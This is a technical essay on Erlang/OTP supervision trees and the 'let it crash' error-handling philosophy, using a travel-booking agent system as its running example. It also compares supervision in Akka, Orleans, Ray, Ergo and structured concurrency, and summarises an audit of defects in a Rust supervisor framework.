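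A separate supervisor for each trip avoids this. Its list contains only that trip's crashes, so the guide's objection to long periods mostly doesn't apply. If no trip takes longer than an hour to arrange, an intensity of 3 and a period of 3,600 seconds allow at most three restarts for the whole job.

### Escalation

When a supervisor gives up, its parent receives the exit signal and applies its own restart rules. If the supervisor was a permanent child, the parent restarts it, and the new supervisor starts its listed children. If the parent has reached its restart limit, it gives up too, and the failure moves up another level. Each step restarts a larger part of the program, which may clear an error whose cause lay outside the process that crashed.

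Nothing restarts the supervisor at the top of the tree. When it ends, so does its application, which is Erlang's unit for starting and stopping a set of processes together. If the application is what Erlang calls permanent, all the other applications and the runtime system stop too.

Restart limits at different levels multiply. Erlang/OTP's guide gives the example of two levels that each allow 10 restarts, so a child that keeps crashing restarts 100 times. Scott's version of the counting code gives 121 starts, because the lower supervisor starts the child 11 times before it gives up, and the upper one starts the lower one 11 times. The guide calls 100 restarts excessive and suggests allowing at most three at the top level, which would reduce the total to 4 × 11, or 44 starts. With the default of one restart at both levels, the total is four starts.

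This multiplication holds only if the upper supervisor's period is long enough to cover successive failures of the supervisor below it. Search's supervisor, with three restarts in 600 seconds, gives up every 480 seconds. If its parent has the default period of five seconds, the last failure no longer counts when the next one occurs, so the parent will keep restarting the supervisor, and Search with it, forever. By the same formula, a parent that allows one restart needs a period of at least 480 seconds. With a period of 600 seconds, it would give up after 960 seconds and eight attempts by Search.

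Escalation is useful when restarting a larger part of the program might help. If a particular web page crashes Search, a larger restart will not help, and letting the failure rise to the top would stop every other traveller's agents. The developer can contain the failure by making each trip's supervisor a transient or temporary child. A supervisor that gives up exits with the reason `shutdown`, which does not count as abnormal, so the parent does not restart a transient supervisor or add to its own restart count.

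This can surprise a programmer who wanted the failure to escalate. The guide's own example specification for a child supervisor uses `transient`. In 2013, Tobias Schlager proposed a patch that would have included the restart limit and the child responsible in the exit reason, so that a process monitoring the supervisor could distinguish a failure from a normal end. His proposal is recorded in a reply by Fredrik (2013), in *Supervisor shutdown reason when reaching max restarts*. Erlang/OTP's current reference page still gives the reason as plain `shutdown`.

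### Ending a supervisor when its job is done

A supervisor for a single trip should end when the trip is booked, but for most of Erlang's history a supervisor with no work left stayed idle until something stopped it. *EEP 56* (Scott and Uhlig, 2021), a proposal for changing Erlang, describes the workarounds programmers had used. Some gave a child the supervisor's pid so that the child could send it an exit signal. Others made the child permanent and set the intensity to 0 so that the supervisor stopped when the child did, but then a crash that a restart could have fixed also ended the job. Others wrote modified copies of the supervisor. The copy in Klarna's file includes a restart type, `intrinsic`, under which a child's normal exit also ends its supervisor.

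Their solution, automatic shutdown, has been part of OTP since version 24. The programmer marks certain children as significant and chooses whether the supervisor stops when any one of them finishes or when all of them have. In the travel example, Mail could be the significant child, with the supervisor set to `any_significant`. When Mail sends the confirmation and ends normally, the supervisor stops Booking, then Search, and then ends.

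When Mail crashes, its restart type determines what happens next. If Mail is transient, the supervisor restarts it, at the risk of sending a second e-mail, and keeps running. If Mail is temporary, the supervisor does not restart it and shuts down just as if Mail had succeeded. A permanent child cannot be significant, because it never finishes.

Scott and Uhlig also identified a case in which the automatic shutdown does not happen. Suppose that Mail is temporary and the strategy is `one_for_all`. If Search crashes, the supervisor stops Mail and does not restart it. Only a child that ends by itself can trigger automatic shutdown, so the supervisor keeps running without Mail, even though Mail's exit was meant to shut it down.

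A supervisor with automatic shutdown should be transient or temporary, because its parent would restart a permanent one after every completed trip. As a result, its failures do not escalate. The supervisor exits with the reason `shutdown` both when the trip is complete and when the supervisor has exceeded its restart limit, so an orchestrator that monitors it cannot determine from that reason whether the traveller has a ticket. The orchestrator needs a separate message from Booking or a stored record.

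### Subagents created on demand

So far the developer has listed the subagents in advance, but an orchestrator's model usually decides during the task which subagents it needs. The orchestrator's program can then call `supervisor:start_child` to add a child to a running supervisor. The supervisor treats the new child like any other until the supervisor itself terminates.

If a supervisor terminates and its parent restarts it, it loses any children added at runtime because it kept their specifications only in memory. The new supervisor calls `init` and starts only the children that `init` returns. A `simple_one_for_one` supervisor always starts with no children, so it loses all of them. A restart also brings back any child that `init` lists but an operator had deleted.

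Suppose an orchestrator starts twelve transient Search subagents, one for each of twelve possible dates, under a `simple_one_for_one` supervisor with the default restart limit. Two of them crash within five seconds. The supervisor gives up and stops the remaining subagents, and its parent replaces it with a new supervisor that has no children. The recovery counts as successful under the supervision rules because the parent's child is running again, but no searches are in progress and the orchestrator may still be waiting for twelve answers.

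An orchestrator that monitors its subagents will detect when they stop. If it still has their tasks, it can then ask the new supervisor to start them again. If the orchestrator has crashed too, the tasks survive only if the program had saved them in storage outside both processes.

Making on-demand subagents temporary prevents this collapse. The supervisor never restarts them, so their crashes never count towards its restart limit, and the other ten searches would have continued after two crashed. The orchestrator would decide whether to repeat those two. The supervisor would still stop all the subagents when its own parent shut it down.

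The loss can also occur one level higher. Scott and Uhlig describe a `simple_one_for_one` supervisor that starts a smaller supervisor on demand for each job. In the travel service, each trip's supervisor would be a dynamic child, with Search, Booking and Mail as its fixed children. If the trip's supervisor were permanent and gave up, its parent would restart it with the same trip details and all three subagents. If the parent failed and restarted, every trip in progress would disappear from the tree, and the program would need a stored record to find any payments already under way.

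## "Let it crash": the argument and its premises

A supervisor restarts a crashed child by fixed rules, without checking whether a restart can help. Erlang programmers defend this policy with the slogan "let it crash", which is easy to misread as permission to write careless code. Armstrong's thesis lists it as one of four slogans about errors. The other three are to leave recovery to another process, to let a process die if it can't do its job, and not to program defensively.

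### What the slogan means

Armstrong reasoned that a computer that has failed completely can't repair itself, so a second computer has to detect the failure and deal with it. He wanted one method for hardware and software errors, so he applied the same arrangement to pairs of processes, with one detecting and handling the other's failure. This keeps recovery code separate from the code that does the work, and the recovery code is often general enough to use in many programs.

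He distinguished errors from exceptions, and "let it crash" applies only to errors. An exception occurs when the runtime system has no way to continue, as in a division by zero. An error occurs when the programmer doesn't know what the program should do. If a program tries to open a file that doesn't exist, the runtime system raises an exception, but this isn't an error if the programmer wrote code to handle it.

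His example comes from a program that translates instructions into numeric codes for a microprocessor. The specification gives a code for `load` and another for `store`:

```erlang
asm(load)  -> 1;
asm(store) -> 2.
```

The specification doesn't define what `asm(jump)` should return if another part of the program calls it. A defensive programmer would add a third line to cover all other instructions, but any number on that line would be a guess, and the microprocessor would execute the wrong instruction. Armstrong left the line out. Without it, Erlang raises an exception, and the process ends unless other code catches the exception.

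Under the full policy, a process stops as soon as it meets an error it can't correct, and another process takes over the recovery. The program also logs the reason in stable storage so that someone can fix the fault later. If the system still can't do the task, it attempts a simpler one. Armstrong reasoned that simpler tasks need simpler software, so they are more likely to succeed. With each step down, the aim shifts from full service towards protecting the system from damage.

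This is very different from ignoring errors, where the program continues with a missing or wrong value and nobody may find out. It also differs from blind retrying, which repeats the same attempt without a record, a limit or an alternative. OTP's supervisor falls between blind retrying and Armstrong's plan, because it has a restart limit but always starts the same task again. Armstrong conceded that even his main case study, an Ericsson network switch called the AXD301, only partly used simpler tasks, and did so by accident. So for most Erlang programs, the argument has to justify restarting the same task.

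### Six premises

Armstrong did not list the conditions under which a crash and a restart leave a system in good order, but his argument needs six:

1. The fault shows itself as a crash.
2. The damage stays inside the process.
3. A known good state exists to restart from.
4. The fault is transient, so a second attempt can succeed.
5. Restarting is cheap.
6. Nothing outside the process has been left half changed.

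The premises about detection and containment are enough to justify stopping a process. The other four concern restarting it, so it may be right to stop a process even when restarting it would be useless.

### Faults that cause no crash, and damage that spreads

Armstrong noted that the runtime system can't recognise an error, and that the only sign of trouble is an exception. For example, an airline's reservation program that adds a tax twice can overcharge passengers for months without crashing.

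Programmers can turn more faults into crashes by adding checks. Armstrong recommended assertions, which test a condition as the program runs and raise an exception if it fails. For example, a program could check that a function finishes within a set time, which would expose an infinite loop. Armstrong also advised against defensive programming, by which he meant code that guesses and carries on. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, used the same term for building processes that check their inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and stop if anything is wrong. The two men therefore disagreed less than their use of the term suggests.

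Checks rarely catch a wrong value that looks plausible. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) corrupted an auction website's data by removing a value, replacing it with an invalid one, or replacing it with one that was valid but wrong, for instance by swapping two users' identifiers. A simple detector that looked for network errors and for words such as "failed" in the site's replies could not find a silently altered bid. To find it, the team had to send every request to a second, intact copy of the site as well and compare the replies, but few ordinary programs have a correct copy running beside them.

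Erlang helps contain faults by giving each process its own memory, so a faulty process cannot overwrite another's data. But the process may have sent a wrong result in a message before it crashed, and restarting it does not retract the message.

Shared resources also let damage spread. Candea and colleagues constructed a case in which one component of a server opened its own database connection, acquired a lock, and shared the connection with a second component. When they restarted only the first component, the connection stayed open and the database kept the lock until the session timed out. Restarting the whole server would have closed the connection and released the lock at once. Restarting a small part therefore contains the damage only if the platform tracks everything that part shares with others.

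### A good state to restart from

A restart returns a program to its initial state, which is often the state its developers understand and have tested best. This is enough for a process that holds nothing of value, such as one that answers a single web request and ends, but not for one that holds the only copy of some data.

*Let It Crash... Except When You Shouldn't* (Vinoski, 2011) describes a loss of this kind in a commercial web video delivery system. One process tracked paying subscribers' usage in an ETS table it owned. While debugging the live system, someone looked up a randomly chosen subscriber several times. When that subscriber logged out, a lookup failed, and the tracking process had no code to handle the failure. The exception ended the process, and all the usage data was lost with its table.

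Erlang had worked as its manual specifies. A supervisor could have started a new tracking process immediately, but its table would have been empty. Vinoski concluded that "let it crash" does not excuse losing vital data, and he doubted that Armstrong had meant it to.

His remedy was to separate the data from the code likely to fail. A small process called a table manager creates the table and names itself as heir, so it receives the table if a later owner ends. It links itself to the worker process, traps exits, and gives the worker the table. If the worker crashes, the manager gets the table back and can pass it to a replacement. The manager does so little that it is extremely unlikely to fail. The vital data then depends on a small trusted core, while the complicated code around it can crash. The table is still in memory, though, so a power failure would destroy it.

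Candea and Fox (2003), in *Crash-Only Software*, proposed that internet services keep all important lasting data in dedicated stores, such as databases. Specialists write these stores and usually handle recovery better than application programmers do. The application then holds only program logic, so it loses no important data when it crashes.

Data that survives a crash can include whatever caused it. A replacement process may read the same bad record and crash again. Candea and colleagues acknowledged that the more data developers move out of an application, the less a restart can clear. They planted valid but wrong values in five places in the application and its server. A restart got the site working again each time, but for four of the five, someone also had to repair the database by hand in the worst case.

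### Whether a second attempt succeeds

Gray, studying failures of computers made by Tandem, divided software faults into two kinds. A Bohrbug, named after Niels Bohr's solid atom, causes the same failure on every attempt. A Heisenbug, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, disappears when someone looks for it or retries the operation.

Jim Gray conjectured that most faults in production software are Heisenbugs, which often disappear when the operation is retried. Reviews, tests and months of use catch the bugs that cause a failure every time, so the remaining ones tend to depend on rare conditions, such as a brief device malfunction, a lack of storage, or two processes reaching the same data in an unlucky order. These conditions have usually changed a little by the second attempt.

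Tandem sold fault-tolerant computers to businesses that needed them to run without interruption. Gray analysed 166 failures that customers had reported over seven months on more than 2,000 systems, which together had run for over 1,300 years. He estimated that customers had reported about half of all failures. After he excluded failures from new products with recurring problems and from discs without a duplicate, 107 remained. Administration and maintenance accounted for 42% of these and software for 25%. He guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code contained several thousand bugs, yet these bugs stopped very few systems.

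To estimate how often a retry works, Gray examined the error logs of one program, the print spooler, on several dozen systems. Each spooler process stopped when it detected a fault, and a partner process tried the operation again. If the partner failed too, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. One of the 132 faults was a Bohrbug, so the retry worked more than 99% of the time.

That figure is too narrow to be a general rate, because it comes from one mature program and covers only the faults that its processes detected. Gray called it the one experiment he had done. He also cited a study of an IBM operating system in which about 90% of software faults had recovery routines, which succeeded 76% of the time. Together these percentages imply that the system recovered from about 68% of software faults.

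According to Armstrong, Ulf Wiger, chief software architect of the Erlang-based AXD301, found that restarting a failed process with the same arguments often worked. When it didn't, restarting the level above generally didn't help either, so Wiger's team built flat supervision trees. His experience supports restarting the failed process but weakens the case for escalating the failure from one supervisor to the next.

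One of Armstrong's examples from the same switch involves a fault that a restart could not fix. In May 2003, a process that collected performance measurements crashed because a function had no clause for the arguments it received. In the trouble report, engineers attributed the crash to a particular combination of measurement settings, and the crash reports stopped only when someone turned the measurements off. This suggests a Bohrbug, although Armstrong introduced the case as a hardware error that the system had corrected.

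Even so, the crash did little harm. The measurement failed, but the report recorded no disturbance to traffic. Armstrong could also use the function and arguments in the log to find the gap in the source code without knowing what the error meant. Stopping the process was the right response even though repeating its work was useless.

Faults outside the program can last just as long. Vinoski gave the example of a process that opens a network connection as it starts. If the remote server is down, every restart fails in the same way until the supervisor gives up. In his view, restarting here helps at best with a short glitch.

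### The cost of a restart

Candea and Fox called a program crash-only if it can stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Any program can lose power, so it needs recovery code anyway, and an orderly shutdown adds more code and more states to test. Recovery code also tends to be unreliable when it runs only after rare accidents, and a crash-only program runs it at every start.

Rebooting cleanly can even take longer than rebooting after a crash. In a comparison Candea and Fox called casual, Windows XP took 61 seconds to reboot cleanly and 48 seconds to reboot after a crash, without losing important data.

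Candea and colleagues ran the microreboot experiments to measure how much a smaller restart saves. They adapted an auction site modelled on eBay so that they could restart its components separately, and kept its important data outside those components. While 500 simulated users browsed and bid, the team introduced three faults, ten minutes apart. In one run they recovered by restarting the whole server process, and in the other by restarting only the affected components.

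| | Whole server process | Affected components only |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one restart | About 19 seconds | 0.4 to 0.8 seconds |
| Failed requests, all three faults | 11,752 | 233 |
| Failed requests per fault, on average | 3,917 | 78 |

The smaller restarts reduced failed requests by 98%. The count is strict because if the last step of placing a bid failed, the earlier steps also counted as failed.

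Wrong guesses also do less harm when each restart loses few requests. Restarting the whole process lost 3,917 requests, about 50 times the 78 lost by restarting a component. An operator could restart components needlessly 49 times, make one useful restart, and still lose slightly fewer requests than with a single correct restart of the whole process.

The benefit of a fast restart depends on tasks being short. Candea and colleagues designed the method for internet services, where the work in progress at any moment is a tiny part of a day's work. A program that has calculated for nine hours without saving its results loses all of that work, even if it restarts in half a second.

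The experiments are weaker evidence of how often a restart cures a real fault. The team listed 26 cases and judged that component restarts could handle 19 of them, though two of these cleared up without any restart. Most of the other seven, such as damaged database tables and memory leaks outside the application, needed a larger restart or a repair. The team found no systematic published study of faults in such systems, so it chose the cases on advice from colleagues in industry. Many were single corruptions of data in memory, which a restart clears easily. A restart would not fix a coding mistake that causes a crash on a particular input, because the same input would cause the crash again.

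### Changes left half made

Suppose a bank's program transfers money by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another, and the program crashes between the two steps. If a new process starts the transfer again, it will subtract the money a second time, so the balance will be wrong even if the restart was quick and the fault was transient.

Gray recognised this problem in backup processes that take over without a record of what the failed process was doing. His solution was the transaction, a group of operations that either all take effect or all have no effect. If the process fails partway, the database undoes the incomplete transaction, so a new process can safely repeat it from the original request.

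Candea and Fox extended the idea to requests between components. For their design to work well, most requests must be idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Sequence numbers can achieve this by letting the receiver recognise a request it has already carried out. For other requests, the system has to undo the first attempt, compensate for it, or accept an inconsistency. They conceded that requiring idempotency might not suit every application.

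On the auction site, automatic retries hid roughly half of the failures from users for four operations the researchers tested. The researchers had decided from their own knowledge which requests were safe to repeat. A general mechanism would have needed information about what each request did to make that decision.

A transaction also covers only the systems that take part in it, so a database can restore its own records but cannot undo a printed page. Some retries in Gray's spooler study may have printed a page twice, and they would still have counted as successes under his method.

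### The AXD301 and its nine nines

Erlang's advocates often cite the AXD301 as proof that the policy works. Ericsson delivered the first one in 1998, and by December 2001 its software contained more than 1.1 million lines of Erlang. Armstrong looked for evidence of recovery in Ericsson's database of trouble reports and presented two cases. One was the measurement crash, and the other occurred in April 2002 during a test in which one processor took over work from another. The software logged several errors, but traffic continued, and the engineers decided not to fix older versions because they saw no obvious harm. These two selected reports show that recovery can work, but not how often it does.

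The best-known claim is much stronger. The essay *The Rise & Fall of Erlang at Ericsson AB* credits the switch with an observed reliability of "nine nines" (99.9999999%), which allows about 0.03 seconds of downtime a year, or 0.6 seconds in 20 years. The typical telephone exchange in Armstrong's thesis could be down for almost three minutes a year.

Armstrong was cautious about the source of this figure. In the thesis, he traced it to a slide presentation about one customer's system of 11 nodes and added that nobody had documented how it was obtained. The arithmetic also gives reason for doubt, because nine nines allows only one second of downtime in a billion seconds, or almost 32 years. If the customer counted each node separately, 11 nodes would take nearly three years to accumulate that much running time, and a shorter period with no recorded downtime could not establish the ninth nine.

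Even an accurate figure would not show how much "let it crash" contributed to the AXD301's reliability. Ericsson built the switch for continuous operation and gave it duplicate hardware. Testing and careful engineering may also have helped, and nobody ran the same switch with a different policy for errors. The record is still good evidence that a very large system built this way can be dependable.

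### Tasks with no simpler version

Armstrong's plan assumes that a system can fall back on a simpler task. An order for goods has no obvious simpler version, since the shop either places it or doesn't. The program could save the order for later or tell the customer that it failed. Both protect the system and are worth doing, but the customer still has no order. For a task like this, the plan reduces to a plain restart, which is safe only if the first attempt left nothing half done.

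Erlang programmers reply that many such failures should never cause a crash. Networks and remote servers fail regularly, so programmers should expect some connection attempts to fail. Vinoski summed up the rule as "Handle what you can, and let someone else handle the rest." He accepted a crash if the process must reach a particular server immediately and can do nothing without it. If the process can wait, use another server, or offer some other service, he thought it should handle the failure itself.

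This agrees with Armstrong's definition of an error, which excludes failures that the programmer foresaw and corrected. Whether a failure is an error can depend on the purpose of the call. If a program looks up a customer who must be in its records, a missing entry is an error and the process should stop, but a missing entry is an ordinary answer if the program is only checking whether the customer exists. Armstrong wanted separate library functions for these two uses so that someone reading the code could see which one the programmer intended.

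The definition makes the policy reasonable, but the programmer still has to decide in advance which failures to expect. In Vinoski's video system, a lookup for a subscriber who had logged out was foreseeable, and a few lines of ordinary code could have handled it. Nobody had written that code, and the usage data would have survived the omission only if another process had been ready to inherit the table.

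## How other actor frameworks changed Erlang's rules

Developers who want supervision outside Erlang usually get it from an actor framework, a library for programs made of isolated units that exchange messages. These frameworks use much of Erlang's vocabulary but do not always follow its rules. They differ on whether a child ends with its parent, whether the framework restarts a failed child by default, and what happens to the child's state and waiting messages.

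| Framework | Does a child end with its parent? | Restart by default? | State and waiting messages after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTP supervisor | Yes | Yes | Both lost |
| Akka Classic | Yes | Yes, after most exceptions | State lost, messages kept |
| Akka Typed | Yes | No | State lost, messages kept |
| Orleans | Actors have no parents | A new copy starts at the next message | Unsaved state and waiting messages lost |
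| Ray | Yes, unless detached | No | State lost, waiting calls fail unless retries are on |
| Ergo supervisor | Yes | Yes, after an abnormal end | State lost, messages kept only on request |
| Structured concurrency | The parent waits for the child | No | No restart |

### Akka Classic

Akka is a toolkit for writing actors on the Java virtual machine. Apache Pekko is a fork of Akka, created because Akka stopped being open source. Pekko has the same supervision rules as Akka, and both include an older API, Classic, and a newer one, Typed.

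In Classic, only an actor can create another actor, and each actor supervises those it creates. According to Apache Pekko's *Classic Supervision*, this guarantees that no actor is orphaned. This rule also removes OTP's separation between supervisors and workers. The travel orchestrator would supervise Search, Booking and Mail, so an error in its own code could disrupt their supervision.

When an actor fails, it suspends itself and all its children and sends its parent a message. The parent then has four options:

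- resume the child with its state intact
- restart it with its state cleared
- stop it permanently
- escalate, which makes the parent itself fail and passes the decision up a level

The parent chooses how to respond based on the type of exception, whereas an OTP supervisor distinguishes only normal from abnormal exits. Apache Pekko's *Classic Fault Tolerance* explains that, by default, the parent restarts a child after an ordinary exception but stops one that failed while initialising. If a child exceeds its restart limit, the parent stops that child and keeps the others running, whereas an OTP supervisor would stop all its children and then itself.

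The same guide demonstrates three of the options with a test actor that holds the number 42. After an arithmetic error, the supervisor resumes the actor, which still holds 42. After a null-pointer error, it restarts the actor, and the number returns to 0. After an illegal-argument error, it stops the actor. Resuming is safe only if the programmer knows that the error left the state undamaged. Apache Pekko's *Supervision and Monitoring* lists three possible causes of failure: a mistake in handling that particular message, a temporary fault in an outside resource, or corrupt state. It recommends clearing the state, since a supervisor usually can't rule out corruption.

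An Akka Classic restart is less visible to other actors than an Erlang one. Other actors keep the same reference to the restarted actor, and the messages waiting for it stay in its mailbox. The new instance continues with the next message, but the framework does not put the failed message back. If an actor fails while handling a search request sent as a message, the sender has to notice the missing answer and ask again. An OTP supervisor would repeat the search if its details were in the child's start arguments.

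### Akka Typed

Typed actors stop after an unhandled exception unless the programmer chooses another strategy. Akka (2017) announced this change, and Akka's and Apache Pekko's *Fault Tolerance* pages still list it as an important difference from Classic. A developer who moves Search to Typed without adding a strategy loses its automatic restarts.

Kuhn (2019), a former leader of the Akka team, explained why the team had redesigned supervision. In Akka Classic, a failed actor could not process messages until its parent had decided what to do, so a busy parent could slow down its children. The parent also had access to its own state when it received the details of each failure. Programmers could come to rely on those details, which could lead to the cascading failures that actors were supposed to prevent. Classic also had no direct way to delay a restart.

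In Typed, the programmer wraps the child's code in a supervision strategy, which runs in the child and determines how to handle failures. The parent learns only that the child has ended, and only if it is watching. Kuhn also argued that creation and termination are simpler to understand without a suspended state in between, and closer to the original actor model. Reactive Design Patterns' *Supervision revisited* likewise lists stopping on failure as part of that model. These are good reasons to move the decision into the child, but they don't determine what the default should be, since the wrapper could restart the child unless the programmer specified otherwise.

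The wrapper makes delayed restarts easy. In Akka's example, the first delay is 0.2 seconds and each later delay is twice the one before, up to ten seconds. A random addition of up to 10% keeps actors that depend on the same broken service from all restarting at once. Eight restarts would include about 33 seconds of waiting, which might outlast a brief outage at a language model provider. In the 2017 version, the actor dropped any messages that arrived during a delay.

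The Akka team also left out the strategy that restarts all siblings together, saying "We don't find that useful". They removed the option to escalate too, but a programmer can get a similar effect by having the parent watch the child. The parent receives a `Terminated` signal when the child ends. If the parent's code doesn't handle the signal, the parent fails with a separate type of exception, defined in Akka's *Class DeathPactException*. A failure can spread up several levels this way if each parent watches its child and none handles the signal.

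Unlike an Erlang link, this rule also takes effect when the child stops normally. An orchestrator that watches Search but doesn't handle `Terminated` will fail as soon as Search has found a flight and stopped. Over an Erlang link, Search's exit with the reason `normal` would have no effect on the orchestrator. A Typed parent that handles the signal can react as it would to an Erlang monitor's message.

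Stopping an actor still stops all its children and their children, as Apache Pekko's *Actor lifecycle* explains. Restarting a parent also stops its children, because its setup code would otherwise create a second set, though the programmer can choose to keep the old ones. A reply in the forum discussion *In what order are actors stopped?* adds that an actor never runs after its parent has terminated, so the parent must wait for its children to terminate first. According to Akka documentation quoted in *Capability of stopping arbitrary, non-child actors*, a child told to stop first finishes its current message. If Booking spends 20 seconds on a payment while handling one message, the orchestrator can't finish stopping during that time.

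Akka Classic let an actor start a child on another machine, and if the parent's machine crashed, the child stopped too. The Akka team found this tie between machines undesirable. They concede that programmers sometimes wanted it, but note that many used the feature without realising what it would do. Akka Typed has no such feature, but a programmer who wants a child to stop when its parent does can have the child watch the parent.

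### Orleans and Ray

Orleans, a Microsoft framework for cloud services, has no supervision trees. *Supervision Without Blocking* (Uwejan and Dogdu, 2026) describes Orleans actors as virtual entities that activate automatically, and programs do not create or destroy them. A program sends a message to an identity, such as "the booking for trip 81", and Orleans starts a copy of that actor on one of its servers if none is running. If that server crashes, the next message to the same identity starts a new copy elsewhere, with only the state that the old one had saved.

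The designers of Orleans wanted programmers with little experience of distributed systems to be able to write cloud services, so they made the framework start and stop actors. Programmers don't have to write restart rules, but a crashed Booking actor stays down until another message arrives for it. Booking also has no parent in Orleans, so a developer who wanted it to stop together with another actor would have to program that.

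Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, has separate settings for restarting actors and retrying calls. By default, it doesn't restart an actor whose process has crashed. `max_restarts` sets how many restarts are allowed, and each restart runs the actor's initialisation code again. `max_task_retries` controls what happens to calls that were waiting or in progress when the actor crashed. The default is zero, which makes these calls fail with an error. At a higher value, Ray sends them again, so a call that had almost finished may run twice.

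The process that created a Ray actor is its owner. If the owner dies, the actor dies too, and Ray doesn't restart it even if it has restarts left. The programmer can prevent this by making the actor detached. A detached actor has no owner, so it can keep running, and restarting within its limit, until the program ends it or the cluster shuts down.

### Ergo

Ergo, a framework for the Go programming language, keeps OTP's four restart strategies but changes how links work. According to Ergo Framework's *Links And Monitors*, a link points one way. If Booking links to the orchestrator, Booking receives an exit signal when the orchestrator ends, but Booking can end without affecting the orchestrator. An Erlang programmer would get this result by having the orchestrator trap exits. Ergo's designers made the change because two-way links can cause unexpected chains of failures. In their example,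 many workers depend on one service, and a crash in one worker shouldn't end the service.

An Ergo supervisor and its child have two links, one in each direction. Ergo Framework's *Supervisor* describes other departures from OTP. By default, the supervisor restarts a child only if it ends abnormally, up to five times in five seconds. When the supervisor gives up, its exit reason shows that it reached the limit and includes the child's original error, whereas OTP's exit reason is just `shutdown`.

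The programmer can also give a child its own restart limit and have the supervisor drop only that child when it exceeds the limit. If a page repeatedly crashed one of an orchestrator's twelve Search subagents, the other eleven would then keep running. But children without their own limit share one, and if together they exceed it, the supervisor stops all its children, including those with their own limits.

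A restarted Ergo process normally begins with an empty mailbox. If its predecessor ended abnormally, an option lets it inherit the waiting messages, except the one the predecessor was processing. The designers left that message out because it may have caused the crash and, if so, would crash each replacement too. The option works under `one_for_one` and `simple_one_for_one`, but not under the two strategies that restart siblings together.

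### Structured concurrency

Some languages and libraries limit a child task's lifetime but don't restart it after a failure. In structured concurrency, a parent starts its tasks inside a scope, a block of code that it cannot leave until all of them have ended. Uwejan and Dogdu cite a 2018 essay by the programmer Nathaniel Smith that argues for this approach. If one task fails, such libraries typically cancel the others and raise the error in the parent, so the programmer has to write a loop to try again.

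This handles a case that Erlang's links do not, in which an orchestrator ends normally before Booking has finished. In a structured program, the orchestrator would wait at the end of the scope for Booking to finish. However, no task can outlive the scope in which it started, so a payment that should continue after the orchestrator's scope has closed would have to belong to a larger scope.

### Auditing supervisors in Rust

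A framework that copies OTP's rules may still fail to enforce them. Uwejan and Dogdu studied this problem in their own framework, ANON, which runs on Tokio, a Rust runtime that schedules tasks cooperatively. A cooperative scheduler can't interrupt a running task until the task reaches a yield point, typically where it waits for something such as a network reply.

The researchers collected three kinds of evidence. Reviewers audited ANON's source code without seeing its design documents, and had to give a file, a line and a specific order of events that would cause a failure for each defect they reported. The reviews ran in pairs, one covering all the code and the other only the latest change. The researchers counted a defect only after tracing its order of events through the code themselves. They checked their claims about OTP against specific versions of its documentation and source code.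 They also read the source code of three other Rust frameworks, ractor, actix and bastion, using a set list of questions about restarts, death notices, kills and aborted supervisors.

The audits and the comparison produced 24 classes of defect, which the researchers grouped into seven families. They then rebuilt ANON to remove them:

| Family | What goes wrong | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stale liveness classification | The supervisor mistakes a crash for a stop that someone requested | One record of each child's condition: running, stopping, restarting or down |
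| Lossy completion signalling | A full queue loses or delays a death or restart notice | The supervisor holds each task's result directly and needs no message |
| Termination-order violations | A child appears dead before its name is free, so its replacement can't register | The supervisor records a death only after the child's cleanup has finished |
| Incarnation identity confusion | A late report about an old child marks its replacement dead | Every copy of a child gets a new number |
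| Group-restart interleavings | A restart of several children collides with a single restart or a stop | A child whose restart fails counts as down, and the group restart can revive it |
| Teardown orphaning | An aborted supervisor leaves its children running | A guard sends each child a kill when the supervisor's data disappears |
| Escalation capacity coupling | A stop or kill waits for space in a full mailbox | Stop requests have their own channel, which never waits |

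Uwejan and Dogdu trace eight of the 24 classes to the decision not to make ANON's supervisor wait while a child starts or stops. An OTP supervisor does wait, so by the time it handles a command, it has either fully processed a child's death or not started to. In ANON, commands, deaths and finished restarts can overlap, so the programmer has to write explicit code to keep them in the order that OTP enforces by blocking.

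For example, suppose Search keeps crashing, and its latest crash notice is still in a queue when an operator asks the supervisor to stop Search. The old ANON supervisor would read an outdated record showing that Search was alive and log the crash as a requested stop, so the crash never counted towards the restart limit. In one configuration, the same error permanently deleted the specification of a worker that should have been restarted.

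#### A late death report

In the old ANON, every newly started child had the same incarnation number, which was supposed to tell one copy of a child from the next. A supervisor could then lose track of a running Search:

1. The supervisor terminates Search and deletes its entry.
2. It starts a new Search under the same name and with the same incarnation number.
3. A delayed report of the old Search's death arrives.
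4. The name and number match the new Search, so the supervisor marks it dead while it is still running.

The supervisor then bases its later decisions on a false record. It could start a second Search while the first is still running, or fail to stop the first when it stops its other children. If the child were Booking, two copies might try to pay.

In the repaired version, a counter gives each copy a new number. If the old Search was copy 1 and the new one is copy 2, the report about copy 1 doesn't match copy 2. Erlang's runtime system provides similar protection by not reusing a process's identifier until it has released everything that belonged to the process.

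#### An orphaned subtree

The other failure begins when something forcibly aborts a supervisor:

1. A trip's supervisor and its three subagents run as separate tasks on Tokio.
2. Tokio aborts the supervisor's task at a yield point.
3. The supervisor's code for stopping its children never runs.
4. Search, Booking and Mail keep running as orphans, because aborting one task doesn't abort the tasks it started.

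A killed Erlang supervisor can't run any more code either, but the runtime system still sends exit signals over its links. A Rust library has to implement this mechanism itself. The researchers found the same kind of defect in bastion and in versions of ractor that predate a 2026 fix.

Their own repair uses destructors, code that Rust runs when a program discards a value. The supervisor's data includes a guard for each child, and when the abort discards that data, each guard's destructor sends its child a kill request. The child reads the request after it finishes its current message, then stops its own children the same way. If the child doesn't end within a grace period, a background task called the reaper aborts it.

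#### The tests

The repaired framework passed all 241 of its tests. One test ended far more children at once than the old queues could have held, and no death report was lost. Another sent a kill to an actor whose mailbox was full at 64 messages. For two of the 24 classes, the researchers temporarily removed the repair and confirmed that the test then failed. This is the study's strongest evidence because it shows that those tests can detect the defects. For the other 22, they argue that the mechanism behind each defect no longer exists.

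They also ran the tests for timing errors ten times. A fault that occurs at random in 1% of runs would still have about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of the ten. Tests that force events into a particular order depend less on chance, but they cover only the orders that someone thought of. Uwejan and Dogdu acknowledge that tests can't rule out further defects.

Most of the evidence comes from a framework that the researchers wrote and then repaired. They found only two of the seven families of defects, lossy signalling and orphaned children, in the other frameworks. The count of 24 defects is therefore a poor guide to how many another framework has, and different auditors might have grouped them differently. The researchers measured neither speed nor memory use, so the repairs' effect on both is unknown.

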